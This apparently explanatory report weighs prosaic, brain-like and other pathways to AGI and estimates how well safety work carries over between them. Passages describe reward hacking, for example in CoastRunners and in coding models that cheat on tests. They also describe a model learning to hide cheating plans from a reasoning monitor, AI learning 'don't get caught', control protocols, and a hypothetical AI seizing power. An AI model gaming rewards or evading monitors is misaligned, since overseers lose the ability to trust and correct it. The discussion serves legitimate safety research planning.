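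### Evidence that current methods are enough

No survey provides probabilities for the pathways, so a planner has to judge the evidence. The case for prosaic AGI rests on how fast current systems are improving. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers drives this progress and should continue until at least 2028. Extrapolating from benchmarks, it forecasts AI that surpasses people at coding and scientific reasoning and can complete projects of several months by itself. Such systems could also speed up AI research, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

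The best-known measure of such progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs for each. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the median expert expected for the year had already happened.

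These numbers are limited evidence about AGI. They come from software tasks, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do three hours of any office work. METR also says that its current set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. And if nobody caught its mistakes, a model with an 80% success rate would complete only about 11% of projects that required it to succeed at ten such tasks in a row.

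Longer horizons are some evidence that current methods are enough, but a system that lacked an essential ingredient could also get better at coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner starts with a 40% probability that nothing essential is missing. She would have expected progress like this with 90% probability if nothing is missing and 60% if something is. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These are equal, so her probability rises from 40% to 50%. To raise it much further, she would need a result that a system missing something essential could hardly ever produce.

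The sceptics' record is a further reason to give the prosaic pathway more weight. In 2019, critics including LeCun pointed out that GPT-2, an early LLM, couldn't reason, show common sense or understand the physical world, and its successors overcame many of these limits within a few years. When members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered readers' questions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that the argument that LLMs are fundamentally limited had been weakened repeatedly, most obviously by the newer "reasoning" models.

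However, developers made those reasoning models by adding a great deal of reward-based training to text prediction. The sceptics who said that LLMs could never reason were wrong, but those who said that text prediction alone wouldn't be enough can cite the same models as evidence. The planner has to decide in advance whether such additions count as prosaic. If she waits and counts every successful addition as one of today's methods, no result can count against the prosaic pathway.

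### Evidence that something is missing

Claims about what LLMs lack need dates as much as capability results do. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (February 2026), the researcher William Marcellino said that LLMs have no memory, can't handle symbolic thought, and learn the patterns of mathematics problems without being able to "do" mathematics. He said they know that "knife" goes with "sharp" but have no model of why anyone would panic at seeing a three-year-old with a knife. He expected them always to fail as complexity rises.

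Three months later METR recorded the jump to a three-hour horizon. This is consistent with the claim that models fail at some level of complexity, since a time horizon measures where they start to fail too often. But that level keeps rising, and Marcellino doesn't show where it will stop. AI systems have also become good enough at hard mathematics that his remark makes sense only as a view about how they get their answers. To judge whether a machine could do dangerous things, a planner needs to know what it can achieve, whatever one calls the process behind it.

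Byrnes makes a more careful case, because he describes an achievement that is still out of reach. He thinks some LLM enthusiasts can't imagine what a system would have left to learn if it could answer every question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult questions from many academic fields. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he responds with the example of building a billion-dollar company without human help. If people were like today's AIs, he writes, they could do narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

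The company example can be roughly compared with METR's trend. Five years of full-time work for one person is about 10,000 hours, and the horizon would have to double nearly 12 times to get there from 3.1 hours. That would take about four years if it doubled every four months, and about seven years if it doubled every seven months. This calculation treats the company as a very long coding task, an assumption Byrnes would reject. Someone who runs a company has to learn things over the years that no textbook covers, and Byrnes thinks imitation limits LLMs to what people have already worked out. He predicts that billions of LLMs left alone for thousands of years would never build up science and an economy from nothing, as humans did, or even invent language unless it was already in their training data.

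Nobody can run that experiment, so a planner needs signs she can observe sooner. She could watch whether time horizons keep growing on tasks that require the model to discover something new, and whether they grow as fast as on ordinary software tasks. A lasting gap between the two kinds of progress would support Byrnes. In a related forecast, Murphy and colleagues' median expert gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That would show some kind of originality, but the forecast doesn't specify which pathway the AI would come from.

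The fact that no LLM has built such a company yet should hardly change the weights. Suppose again that a planner gives 40% to the claim that nothing essential is missing. If the claim is true, there is still perhaps a 95% chance that no AI would have managed this by 2026, because systems aren't good enough yet, compared with 100% if the claim is false. Her probability therefore falls from 40% to about 39%. She should lower the prosaic weight further only as far as she is convinced by Byrnes's explanation of why LLMs will go on failing.

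Other lists of missing parts are longer. The AAAI panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked humans' structured memory of past events, The Decoder reported in 2025. Byrnes's list also includes continual learning and planning with a learned model. If these are essential and can't be added to LLMs, probability shifts mainly to the brain-like category. If engineers can add them, the result might be a hybrid, and the planner again has to decide which category the overlap belongs in.

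An AI system can also lack a skill for reasons that don't favour any pathway. One sceptic on an online forum argued that current methods can't lead to AGI because AI models don't learn from video as well as LLMs learn from text. But blind people have general intelligence, so poor vision alone can't rule AGI out. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI makes a better version of this argument, which is that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume everyone shares, and that a system that only watches can't learn how to act, while one that acts can test its ideas about cause and effect. Yet the chapter accepts that a body isn't strictly necessary for this. Byrnes points out that the author Christopher Nolan had quadriplegia all his life, and that if some aspect of having a body does matter, engineers could give an AGI a virtual body or a robot. They could do the same for an LLM, so believing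 that embodiment matters doesn't by itself favour brain-like AGI over prosaic AGI.

### Weights that depend on the date

Much of the disagreement about pathways is disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Christiano argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, it is much more likely to be prosaic, because people will have had less time to find new ideas. The argument from 80,000 Hours also supports this, since the organisation is most confident about the years up to 2028. A planner should therefore distinguish her overall probability for a pathway from her probability for it given that AGI arrives in a particular period.

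The table combines dates for AGI with weights for the pathways. The dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The weights are invented.

| If AGI arrives | Chance of this period | Prosaic | Brain-like | Other |
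|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2040–2050 | 25% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 2051–2065 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2066–2100 | 25% | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| **Overall weight** | **100%** | **40%** | **40%** | **20%** |

To get the overall weight for a pathway, the planner multiplies its weight in each period by the chance of that period and adds up the results. For prosaic AGI this is 0.25 × (80% + 45% + 25% + 10%) = 40%. Brain-like AGI also gets 40%, but if the planner learned that AGI would arrive by 2039, she would consider prosaic AGI more than five times as likely.

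Suppose a colleague accepts every pathway weight in the table but expects AGI sooner, and gives the four periods 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. His overall weights are then about 60% for prosaic AGI, 28% for brain-like AGI and 12% for the rest. If the two planners compared only their overall weights, they might argue about neuroscience even though they disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

The colleague may have a point about the dates. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically important tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. A planner who worries about less capable systems should expect them earlier. The experts' forecast for METR's horizons was also nearly out of date before the survey closed, though one quick result on software tasks is weak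 evidence about when an AI will be able to do every office job.

The invented weights assume that early AGI would probably be prosaic, but there is some evidence against relying too heavily on that assumption. Müller and Bostrom found no meaningful connection between the approaches their respondents ticked and the dates they predicted. The respondents each ticked so many approaches that a connection would have been hard to see, and they answered before LLMs gave anyone a reason to associate one approach with early dates. Still, a planner can't assume that experts who favour today's methods also expect AGI soon, and should ask them about both.

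Such weights change even when nobody learns anything about algorithms. If 2039 passes without AGI, the planner crosses out the top row of the table and averages the remaining three. The probability of prosaic AGI then falls from 40% to about 27%, while brain-like AGI rises to about 48% and "other" to 25%.

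## Judging how much safety work carries over between pathways

A planner has less reason to worry about shifts in the weights on different pathways if the safety work she pays for will be useful whichever kind of AGI arrives. To judge this, she can estimate the work's carry-over, which is its value if AGI came by another pathway, divided by its value on its own pathway. A carry-over of 1 means the work is just as useful on the other pathway, and 0 means it is useless there. Rules for keeping an experimental AI off the open internet might score close to 1, and a study of how one chatbot answers medical questions might score close to 0.

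Safety work can carry over better from one pathway to another than in the reverse direction. That depends on whether the new systems have the features that the work relies on. A method for writing safe reward functions would help with LLMs, because developers train them partly by reward. But a method for reading an LLM's written reasoning would not help with an agent that never writes its reasoning down. An estimate of carry-over for a whole pathway averages over all of its safety work, so it can change when researchers switch methods, even if the AI systems stay the same.

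### Christiano and Byrnes on the overlap

Christiano argued in 2016 that work on prosaic AGI would probably be useful even if people built something else. He thought that whatever they built was likely to use many of the same techniques, and that if those techniques made alignment hard, somebody would have to deal with that anyway. He also thought that studying a concrete system available now was one of the best ways to make progress, even for people who are sure that AI will go through at least one qualitative change.

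He put an upper bound on how much researchers are slowed by not knowing the details of a future design. Suppose one detail is unknown, and each possibility needs a completely different approach to alignment. If researchers bet on the most likely possibility, which has probability p, then on average a fraction p of their work will be useful. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, which is 2 if p is 50%. The same calculation applies to pathways, except that if a fraction c of the work carries over to the other pathways, the expected useful share rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. A planner who gives prosaic AGI a 40% probability and thinks 30% of prosaic safety work carries over should expect 58% of that work to be useful, so perfect foresight would speed her up by a factor of only about 1.7.

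Byrnes thinks c is close to zero for LLM safety. In the July 2024 version of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* he saw "hardly any overlap" between making LLM-like AGI safe and making brain-like AGI safe, but "substantial overlap" between brain-like AGI and actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Even for that broad family, he said only that he expected his series to be "at least a little bit relevant and helpful".

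Christiano and Byrnes also disagree about how much recent AI progress has changed the alignment problem. *Foom & Doom 2* quotes Christiano writing in 2023 that more than ten years had brought "essentially no changes to the basic paradigm that would be relevant to alignment". Byrnes considers MuZero and the first LLMs, which both appeared in those years, wildly different from an alignment perspective. He accepts that brain-like AGI would be a kind of machine learning, so he and Christiano can agree about which techniques the systems share and still disagree about which of those techniques matter for safety.

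### Why the same tool can work on one system and fail on another

The penalty that keeps an LLM close to its earlier behaviour during RLHF illustrates Byrnes's argument. It stops the output from collapsing into nonsense, which makes the model both safer and more useful, so every developer has a reason to apply it.

A brain-like AGI would have no useful earlier behaviour to stay close to, so the same penalty would keep its behaviour close to random. Developers would have to weaken the penalty to get a capable system, and would lose the protection by doing so.

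Human ratings would also have a different effect on a brain-like AGI than on an LLM. Byrnes imagines an LLM researcher proposing to collect examples of good and bad behaviour, train a network to tell them apart, and use it as the reward function for a brain-like AGI. He objects that this reward would fit both "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things". RLHF has the same ambiguity, but he expects a brain-like AGI to learn the second rule because it lacks the human habits that an LLM inherits.

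Byrnes therefore wants a reward function in readable code that responds to what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. He guesses that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Finding those lines is largely a neuroscience project, and few of today's LLM methods would help.

The term "reinforcement learning" can make the overlap look larger than it is. *RL in Name Only?* examines the usual mathematical description of reward training for LLMs, in which the state of the world is just the text so far and each action adds to it. It argues that this assumption and a second one reduce the problem to a special case that hardly needs reinforcement learning. Reward training also teaches much more slowly than imitation. As a reader commented under Byrnes's later post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative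 learning not RL*, a model that imitates learns something from every token (a word or piece of a word), while reward training needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach anything new.

Even so, Byrnes's argument implies that more safety work carries over from brain-like AGI to prosaic AGI than the reverse. He doubts that LLMs will reach AGI, but if they do, he expects developers to get there by relying much more on reward and much less on human text, and by adding open-ended learning. Safety work on brain-like AGI would then apply to prosaic AGI too. Some evidence suggests that reward can already do more than select among an LLM's existing habits. Liu and colleagues (2025), in "ProRL", used rewards to train an LLM for an unusually long time and reported that it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

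Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagrees with Byrnes about the first direction too. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that RLHF, interpretability and control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) would transfer straightforwardly between LLMs and systems like MuZero. He gave a reason in his reply to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that nearly every approach to AI allows engineers to mix imitation with reward. An early brain-like system would probably perform better if given a huge amount of good human data to imitate, he argued, even though human brains don't learn that way. He added that engineers might also use an LLM as one of its parts.

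Greenblatt points out that imitation took Go programs most of the way to human level, but developers later dropped it. DeepMind's first AlphaGo started by copying moves from human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. If brain-like AGI follows the same course, safety methods that depend on habits copied from humans would work on the early versions and fail on the later, more dangerous ones. Mixing in imitation therefore helps safety work carry over only for as long as developers have a reason to keep using it.

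### What survived the move to language models

Safety researchers have already been through a change as large as the one Byrnes expects, but in the opposite direction. In 2017 many of them studied agents that learned games and simulated tasks from reward, and five years later most studied LLMs. How well their methods carried over is evidence about moving from reward-trained agents to LLMs, and only indirect evidence about the reverse.

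Learning from human preferences carried over best. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, using this early form of RLHF. The method went wrong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. One agent trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

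OpenAI's researchers later applied the same loop of comparisons, predicted ratings and reward training to LLMs, but they had to redo much of what surrounded it. They started from a model that could already write, added the penalty for drifting, and usually trained the model on answers written by people before asking for comparisons. The raters' job also became harder, because they could easily recognise a backflip but might not notice that a fluent answer was false.

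Byrnes can accept this history without changing his mind, because the procedure stayed the same while its role changed. In 2017 the robot had to learn the backflip from scratch using the reward, as a brain-like AGI would have to learn its behavior. The experiment shows that a learned reward can teach a simple skill this way. But Byrnes worries about agents that can plan around their supervisors, and the experiment couldn't show whether the same kind of reward would be safe for them.

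Examples of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, were a mainstay of alignment discussions until ChatGPT appeared. In one from 2016, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found it could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Byrnes recalls that after ChatGPT the worry became almost a joke, because an LLM asked to help make paperclips will help in a normal human way. Interest revived when developers began to reward models for passing tests and the models cheated.

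The diagnosis still applies, since a score still isn't the same as the goal behind it. But detection had to change, because a few seconds of video were enough to reveal what the boat was doing, while a coding model's cheat can be one line among thousands. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation", had one LLM read another's written reasoning, which often contained explicit plans to cheat. When they also penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

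Some of the new remedies work only on systems that understand instructions, so they could not have been used on the boat. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes one called "inoculation prompting", in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to treat mild misbehaviour as permission for worse.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, kept their aims but replaced many of their tools when they moved from image networks to LLMs. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues (2020) examined an image-recognition network and found units that responded to curves, along with the connections that combined them into detectors for larger shapes. One of their tools adjusted an image bit by bit until it excited a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Researchers can't adjust a sentence that smoothly,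 so many turned to sparse autoencoders for LLMs. These are networks meant to separate a model's activity into meaningful parts. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made them a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

A simpler tool, the linear probe, needed much less reworking. Researchers record a network's internal activity on labelled examples and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from that activity. Probes have worked on image networks, on LLMs and on AlphaZero, a system much closer to MuZero. In "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero", McGrath and colleagues (2022) used them to find human chess concepts in the network. This is some of the best evidence for Greenblatt's view, because AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself and had no human games to imitate.

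### The symbolic AI counterexample

These three lines of work are a biased sample, because people remember the methods that survived. Sceptics point to an earlier counterexample, the decades when many researchers expected to reach general intelligence by writing down facts and logical rules. If those researchers had also spent that time on the safety of such programs, they might have learned little about today's systems. They would probably have developed ways to check a set of rules for contradictions, or to prove that no chain of rules leads to a forbidden action. These methods need a list of rules to check, but an LLM has billions of adjustable numbers instead.

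Even in that case, some of the problems would have been recognisable. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a symbolic program that gave credit to rules that helped make valuable discoveries. One rule gained credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. Someone who had studied this rule would have understood the boat's behaviour, but would have had no tool for preventing it.

Brain-like AGI is probably closer to LLMs than symbolic AI is, because it would also be a learning algorithm with many adjustable parameters. Probes would have something to measure in both. But the counterexample suggests that a problem can carry over even when its solution doesn't. It is also a reason to rate tools as unlikely to carry over if they rely on a feature only one pathway has, however successful they are today.

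### Judging present methods

The following scores are illustrative judgements of how far six kinds of prosaic safety work would carry over to brain-like AGI.

**Reading written reasoning** gets 0.1. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue for this method in "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors". An LLM has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, whereas a brain-like AGI could think for weeks without producing any text. Supervisors would still benefit from the lesson that punishing a system for visible bad intentions can teach it to hide them.

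Probing internal activations gets 0.4, mainly because of the AlphaZero result. Two difficulties reduce the score. A probe for deception needs examples that researchers know to be deceptive, and these would be hard to collect from a system unlike any they had studied. If the network keeps learning, a probe might also start measuring something else, so researchers would have to keep refitting it.

**Training on written principles** is the most closely tied to LLMs. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers using a list of principles, and developers then train it on the results. Byrnes thinks this favours some of the habits the model learned from text over others. A brain-like AGI could read the principles and understand them perfectly, but he expects it would treat them as facts about what its programmers want, with little or no effect on what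 it wants itself.

Arb Research's review lists the assumptions behind this whole style of alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model by training on its outputs. Two of them are that the model has learned roughly human concepts and that it would find deception hard without practice. A brain-like AGI might share many human concepts, since it would learn about the same world, but it would have plenty of chances to practise deception. The score is 0.1 because someone designing a reward function could reuse the work of stating clearly what people want.

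Reward design gets 0.4, though work in this group varies widely. An environment that checks one kind of computer program is useful only for models that write such programs. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more general method, MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, including any that prepared a cheat. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later, so the agent gains nothing from preparations that the overseer doesn't approve of. It reduced cheating both in LLMs and in simple grid-world agents that could block a camera to collect undeserved reward. However, the agent can't learn strategies whose merit the overseer fails to see, and a brain-like AGI may owe much of its ability to such strategies.

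A theorem in the **formal theory of agents** applies to every system that meets its conditions, whether or not the system uses text or a particular network, but a real system may not meet them. For example, some theories treat an advanced agent as caring only about how the world ends up. Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI could also care about what happens along the way. In his example, an AI wants its user to have power. If it cares only about the outcome, it might lock the user up somewhere safe, seize power, and hand it over later, whereas if it wants the user to stay in power continuously, it has a reason to accept correction throughout.

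A commenter objected that some of these preferences might not last. An AI that dislikes personally committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, whereas an AI that wants more people to live would want its successor to share the aim. This argument applies to any AI that can build another, whatever its pathway. Theory gets 0.5, because the questions transfer well but nobody knows whether either kind of AGI will fit the models.

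Security and evaluation together get 0.6, though security alone would get much more and evaluation less. Isolated test computers, limited permissions and activity logs work without any knowledge of how an AI thinks. Byrnes wants people to work out such test protocols before brain-like AGI looks important. Control research also relies little on an AI's good intentions, because it assumes the system is trying to get around its safeguards.

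Many control schemes need a weaker, trusted AI to watch the stronger one. Byrnes considers LLMs trustworthy enough for this but not competent enough, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. He adds that supervising could corrupt a trustworthy AI, because it would have to learn the same new ideas that had changed the motives of the AI it was watching.

Evaluations carry over less well because their results go out of date if an agent keeps learning. How well company safety practices carry over depends on how much hardware training requires. Byrnes expects that researchers could train a brain-like AGI on something like one gaming graphics card, and that tens of thousands of groups could do so once the method was known. Practices that a few large companies follow in their data centres would then cover only a small part of the danger. Greenblatt expects that, more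 than a year before anyone can do this on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If he is right, the companies' security would matter much more.

The research agenda High-Actuation Spaces raises the broader worry that safety methods built for today's computing substrate may fail on a different one. A probe needs a record of a network's activity as lists of numbers, which is easy to obtain from ordinary chips. Researchers might not be able to get that record from hardware that computed with physical processes nobody could copy or pause. This worry applies mostly to the "other" category. Byrnes expects conventional chips to be able to run brain-like algorithms, just as programmers can compile the same C code for different processors.

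### Carry-over between the three categories

To combine the six scores into one number, a planner needs to know how prosaic researchers divide their time. As an invented example, suppose they spend 20% on written reasoning, 20% on probing, 25% on written principles, 10% on reward design, 5% on theory, and 20% on security and evaluation. The weighted average of the scores is then 0.31. If the people working on written principles moved to security and evaluation, the average would rise to about 0.44.

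The table rounds the first figure to 0.3 and adds figures for the other five directions. All six are judgements, and the two that start from "other" refer to work on whole brain emulation. Someone who agrees with Byrnes might lower the first figure to 0.1, and someone who agrees with Greenblatt might raise it to 0.6. That difference is large enough that it can change how a planner should divide her budget.

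| Safety work on | If AGI turns out to be | Carry-over (judgement) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic | Brain-like | 0.3 | Probes found chess concepts in AlphaZero, and MONA worked on grid-world agents. Written reasoning and principles depend on human text. |
| Brain-like | Prosaic | 0.4 | Preference learning and the study of reward hacking moved from game agents to LLMs. The figure rises if developers rely more on reward. |
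| Prosaic | Other | 0.2 | Security applies to any software. Probes may fail on unfamiliar hardware. |
| Brain-like | Other | 0.3 | An emulation would share the brain's learning machinery and drives. Little may apply to an unknown design. |
| Other | Prosaic | 0.1 | Checking that a copied brain kept its drives has no close counterpart in an LLM. |
| Other | Brain-like | 0.3 | Knowing how the brain produces compassion would help programmers write a reward function. |

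## Counting who already works on each pathway

Planners need to know how many people already work on each pathway, as well as how well safety work carries over between pathways. The first people to study a problem can take its easiest and most important questions, leaving later researchers to look for what they missed. Nobody publishes a head count by pathway, but a planner can build a rough one from a survey that Arb Research, a research consultancy, compiled for other purposes.

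### How Arb Research counted

Arb Research has reviewed technical AI safety three times, most recently for the year to 30 November 2025. The latest review divides the field into about 70 research agendas and, for many of them, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their working week on a topic count as one FTE.

The team collected about 3,300 links to papers, forum posts and other pages and kept about 800. An LLM did some of the first sorting, and people did the rest. The team spent about two hours on each entry and say they are non-specialists in almost all of the material. They also asked 50 safety researchers to quickly review the parts closest to their expertise.

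These methods favour established research. The team used only public information and admits that it mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. It was therefore more likely to miss someone starting work on an unfamiliar kind of AGI than someone who publishes on LLMs. Small entries also got less scrutiny than they needed. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a software consultancy, pointed out that all three papers listed for its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and Arb Research corrected the titles.

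Many of the estimates are very broad, such as 5 to 50 FTE for control research and 10 to 100 for reading models' written reasoning. The review names funders but doesn't compile funding totals, so a planner can often see who pays for an agenda but not how much. It gives only a few amounts, including more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for research on how bad training in a narrow area can make a model misbehave generally, and $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Center for AI Safety. Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded the review.

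### The estimates by pathway

The table gives Arb Research's estimates for eleven agendas. The third column is a judgement about which pathway each one mainly serves.

| Agenda | Estimated FTE | Best fit | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment of LLMs | Over 500 | Prosaic | Most of the industry |
| Safeguards around models in use | Over 100 | Prosaic | Most of the big AI companies |
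| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | Prosaic | None |
| Control | 5–50 | Mainly prosaic | None |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 20–70 | Prosaic or brain-like | Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving, two universities |
| Human inductive biases | 4 | Prosaic or brain-like | Google DeepMind, academic groups |
| "Neglected approaches" | 15 | Several | AE Studio |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Brain-like | Astera Institute |
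| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 10–100 | Several | Coefficient Giving, the UK research agency ARIA, others |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | Prosaic or other | Coefficient Giving, ARIA, the Gates Foundation, others |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Several | Coefficient Giving, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute, others |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that at least 100 people work on iterative alignment of LLMs for every person who works on brain-like AGI safety. Arb Research says the field is growing by about 20% a year. If both agendas grew at that rate, iterative alignment would gain at least 100 people in a year and brain-like AGI safety at most one.

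A planner can't add up the rows to get a total for each pathway, because the same person may appear in several. Byrnes is listed under both brain-like AGI safety and reinforcement learning safety. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, appears under at least four agendas. The largest row still gives a minimum. If the estimates are right, prosaic safety has more than 500 people, however much the other rows overlap.

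The brain-like total depends far more on where the planner puts reinforcement learning safety than on whether Byrnes has no full-time colleagues or four. Reinforcement learning safety researchers study what goes wrong when a system learns from a faulty reward, which is close to the problem Byrnes works on. If the planner counted all of them as brain-like, along with the four people who compare how brains and neural networks learn, and nobody appeared twice, the total would rise from 1–5 to 25–79. With 500 people working on iterative alignment, the ratio of iterative alignment to brain-like researchers would then fall to between 20 to 1 and 6 to 1.

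The review has no entry for whole brain emulation. Some people study how to emulate a brain, but a planner counting safety work on emulation would have to look elsewhere.

### Agendas that serve more than one pathway

Several agendas are hard to assign to one pathway because they depend little on how an AI system works inside. In Guaranteed-Safe AI, for example, a system has to show that its output meets a formal specification, according to a mathematical model of the world. If the output is computer code, a checker could test it regardless of whether an LLM or a brain-like AGI wrote it. In the learning-theoretic agenda, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, researchers are trying to develop a theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.

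Splitting people whose work applies to several pathways among those pathways would understate their contribution. If the planner divided the three FTEs on the learning-theoretic agenda equally among the three categories, each would get one, but a theorem that applies to all three is as useful to each as if the researchers had worked only on that category. She should instead count all three FTEs in every category where she expects their results to apply. The category counts will then add up to more than the number of people in the field, so she shouldn't add them together.

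Scientist AI is hard to classify for a different reason. Its researchers want to build powerful models that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. They could do this with today's methods, which would make their work prosaic, but they are also trying to get people to build a particular kind of AI.

Some individual researchers work on the boundary between the prosaic and brain-like pathways. *My research agenda and work* describes an attempt to predict how developers will add continual learning and executive function (the ability to manage one's own work) to LLMs, and what alignment problems this will cause. It presents this as the most likely route to AI capable of taking control, but accepts that Byrnes's kind of AGI could overtake it. A planner could count this work as prosaic because it starts from LLMs, but much of it concerns features that Byrnes associates with brain-like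 AGI.

### Google DeepMind's bet on current methods

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed published defences of a choice of pathway. It assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It defines that paradigm as scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. Its examples include AlphaGo as well as LLMs. It clearly excludes only emulated people and systems that hardly learn.

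Brain-like AGI could fit this definition, since it would learn and plan, but the safety plans are narrower than the definition. Shah and colleagues focus on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) and on measures that engineers can easily add to existing development. They leave for later research the possibility of "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns new concepts while in use. Byrnes considers this a central danger.

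Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift because models seemed too weak at learning new things while in use. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, but this is out of date because later models solve most of the original puzzles. Their other reason was that LLM designs give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning so that training can run in parallel. The newer puzzle scores don't refute that argument, but they make it more urgent to check whether goal drift is still a distant problem. Shah and colleagues asked for continued monitoring of models' ability to learn while in use.

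They consider two ways their main assumption could be wrong. The first is that current methods might stop improving. They argue against this by noting that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and by citing an estimate that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's is feasible by 2030. If progress stopped anyway, much of their research would no longer be relevant, but there would also be less danger.

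The second possibility is that a new paradigm might replace the current one. They argue that companies have already invested in hardware and skills for current methods, that continued progress gives people little reason to look elsewhere, and that no rival comes close. They admit that the rising cost of training could push investors towards cheaper methods, and that the history of science contains many paradigm shifts. A new paradigm would make many of their plans inappropriate, and they would have to rethink their approach.

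The argument from investment is convincing against a rival that also needs enormous data centres, but weaker against brain-like AGI if Byrnes is right that one graphics card could be enough to train it. A few researchers might find the algorithm even if nearly all the money went to LLMs.

Shah and colleagues accept this gap partly because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and therefore want safety measures that a company could apply at short notice. They also think longer-term research is worth funding, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason), the science of deep learning, and formal methods. Their priorities make sense for a company, which has most influence over the systems it builds. But if every organisation followed the same reasoning, nobody would prepare for a new paradigm.

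### Other organisations' choices

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was an early example of a group that divided its effort between two lines of research. Its 2014 agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, asked how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, however it was built. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues added a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", for the case where advanced AI resembled the machine learning of the time. About half of MIRI's research team moved to the new agenda. Within roughly a year, most of them had left or gone on leave, and MIRI largely set the agenda aside. In a small organisation, two or three departures can undo a planned even split.

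Brain-like AGI safety is even more exposed, because Arb Research lists only one name and one funder for it. The Foresight Institute's page for Byrnes's talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* describes him as a research fellow at Astera and a former physicist. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he says his threat model hasn't changed since 2019, when he was writing about AGI safety as a hobby.

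His plans changed much more than his threat model. By the end of 2024 he thought he had made great progress on how the brain might produce compassion and norm-following, and he expected less from further neuroscience. He spent 2025 trying to apply what he had learned to alignment, and found this work much slower and less satisfying. When a pathway has only one to five researchers, how one of them decides to spend the year can determine which problems get any attention.

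Astera supports Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, but Arb Research also lists the institute as a funder of research on the geometry of representations inside neural networks. That research mostly concerns existing models.

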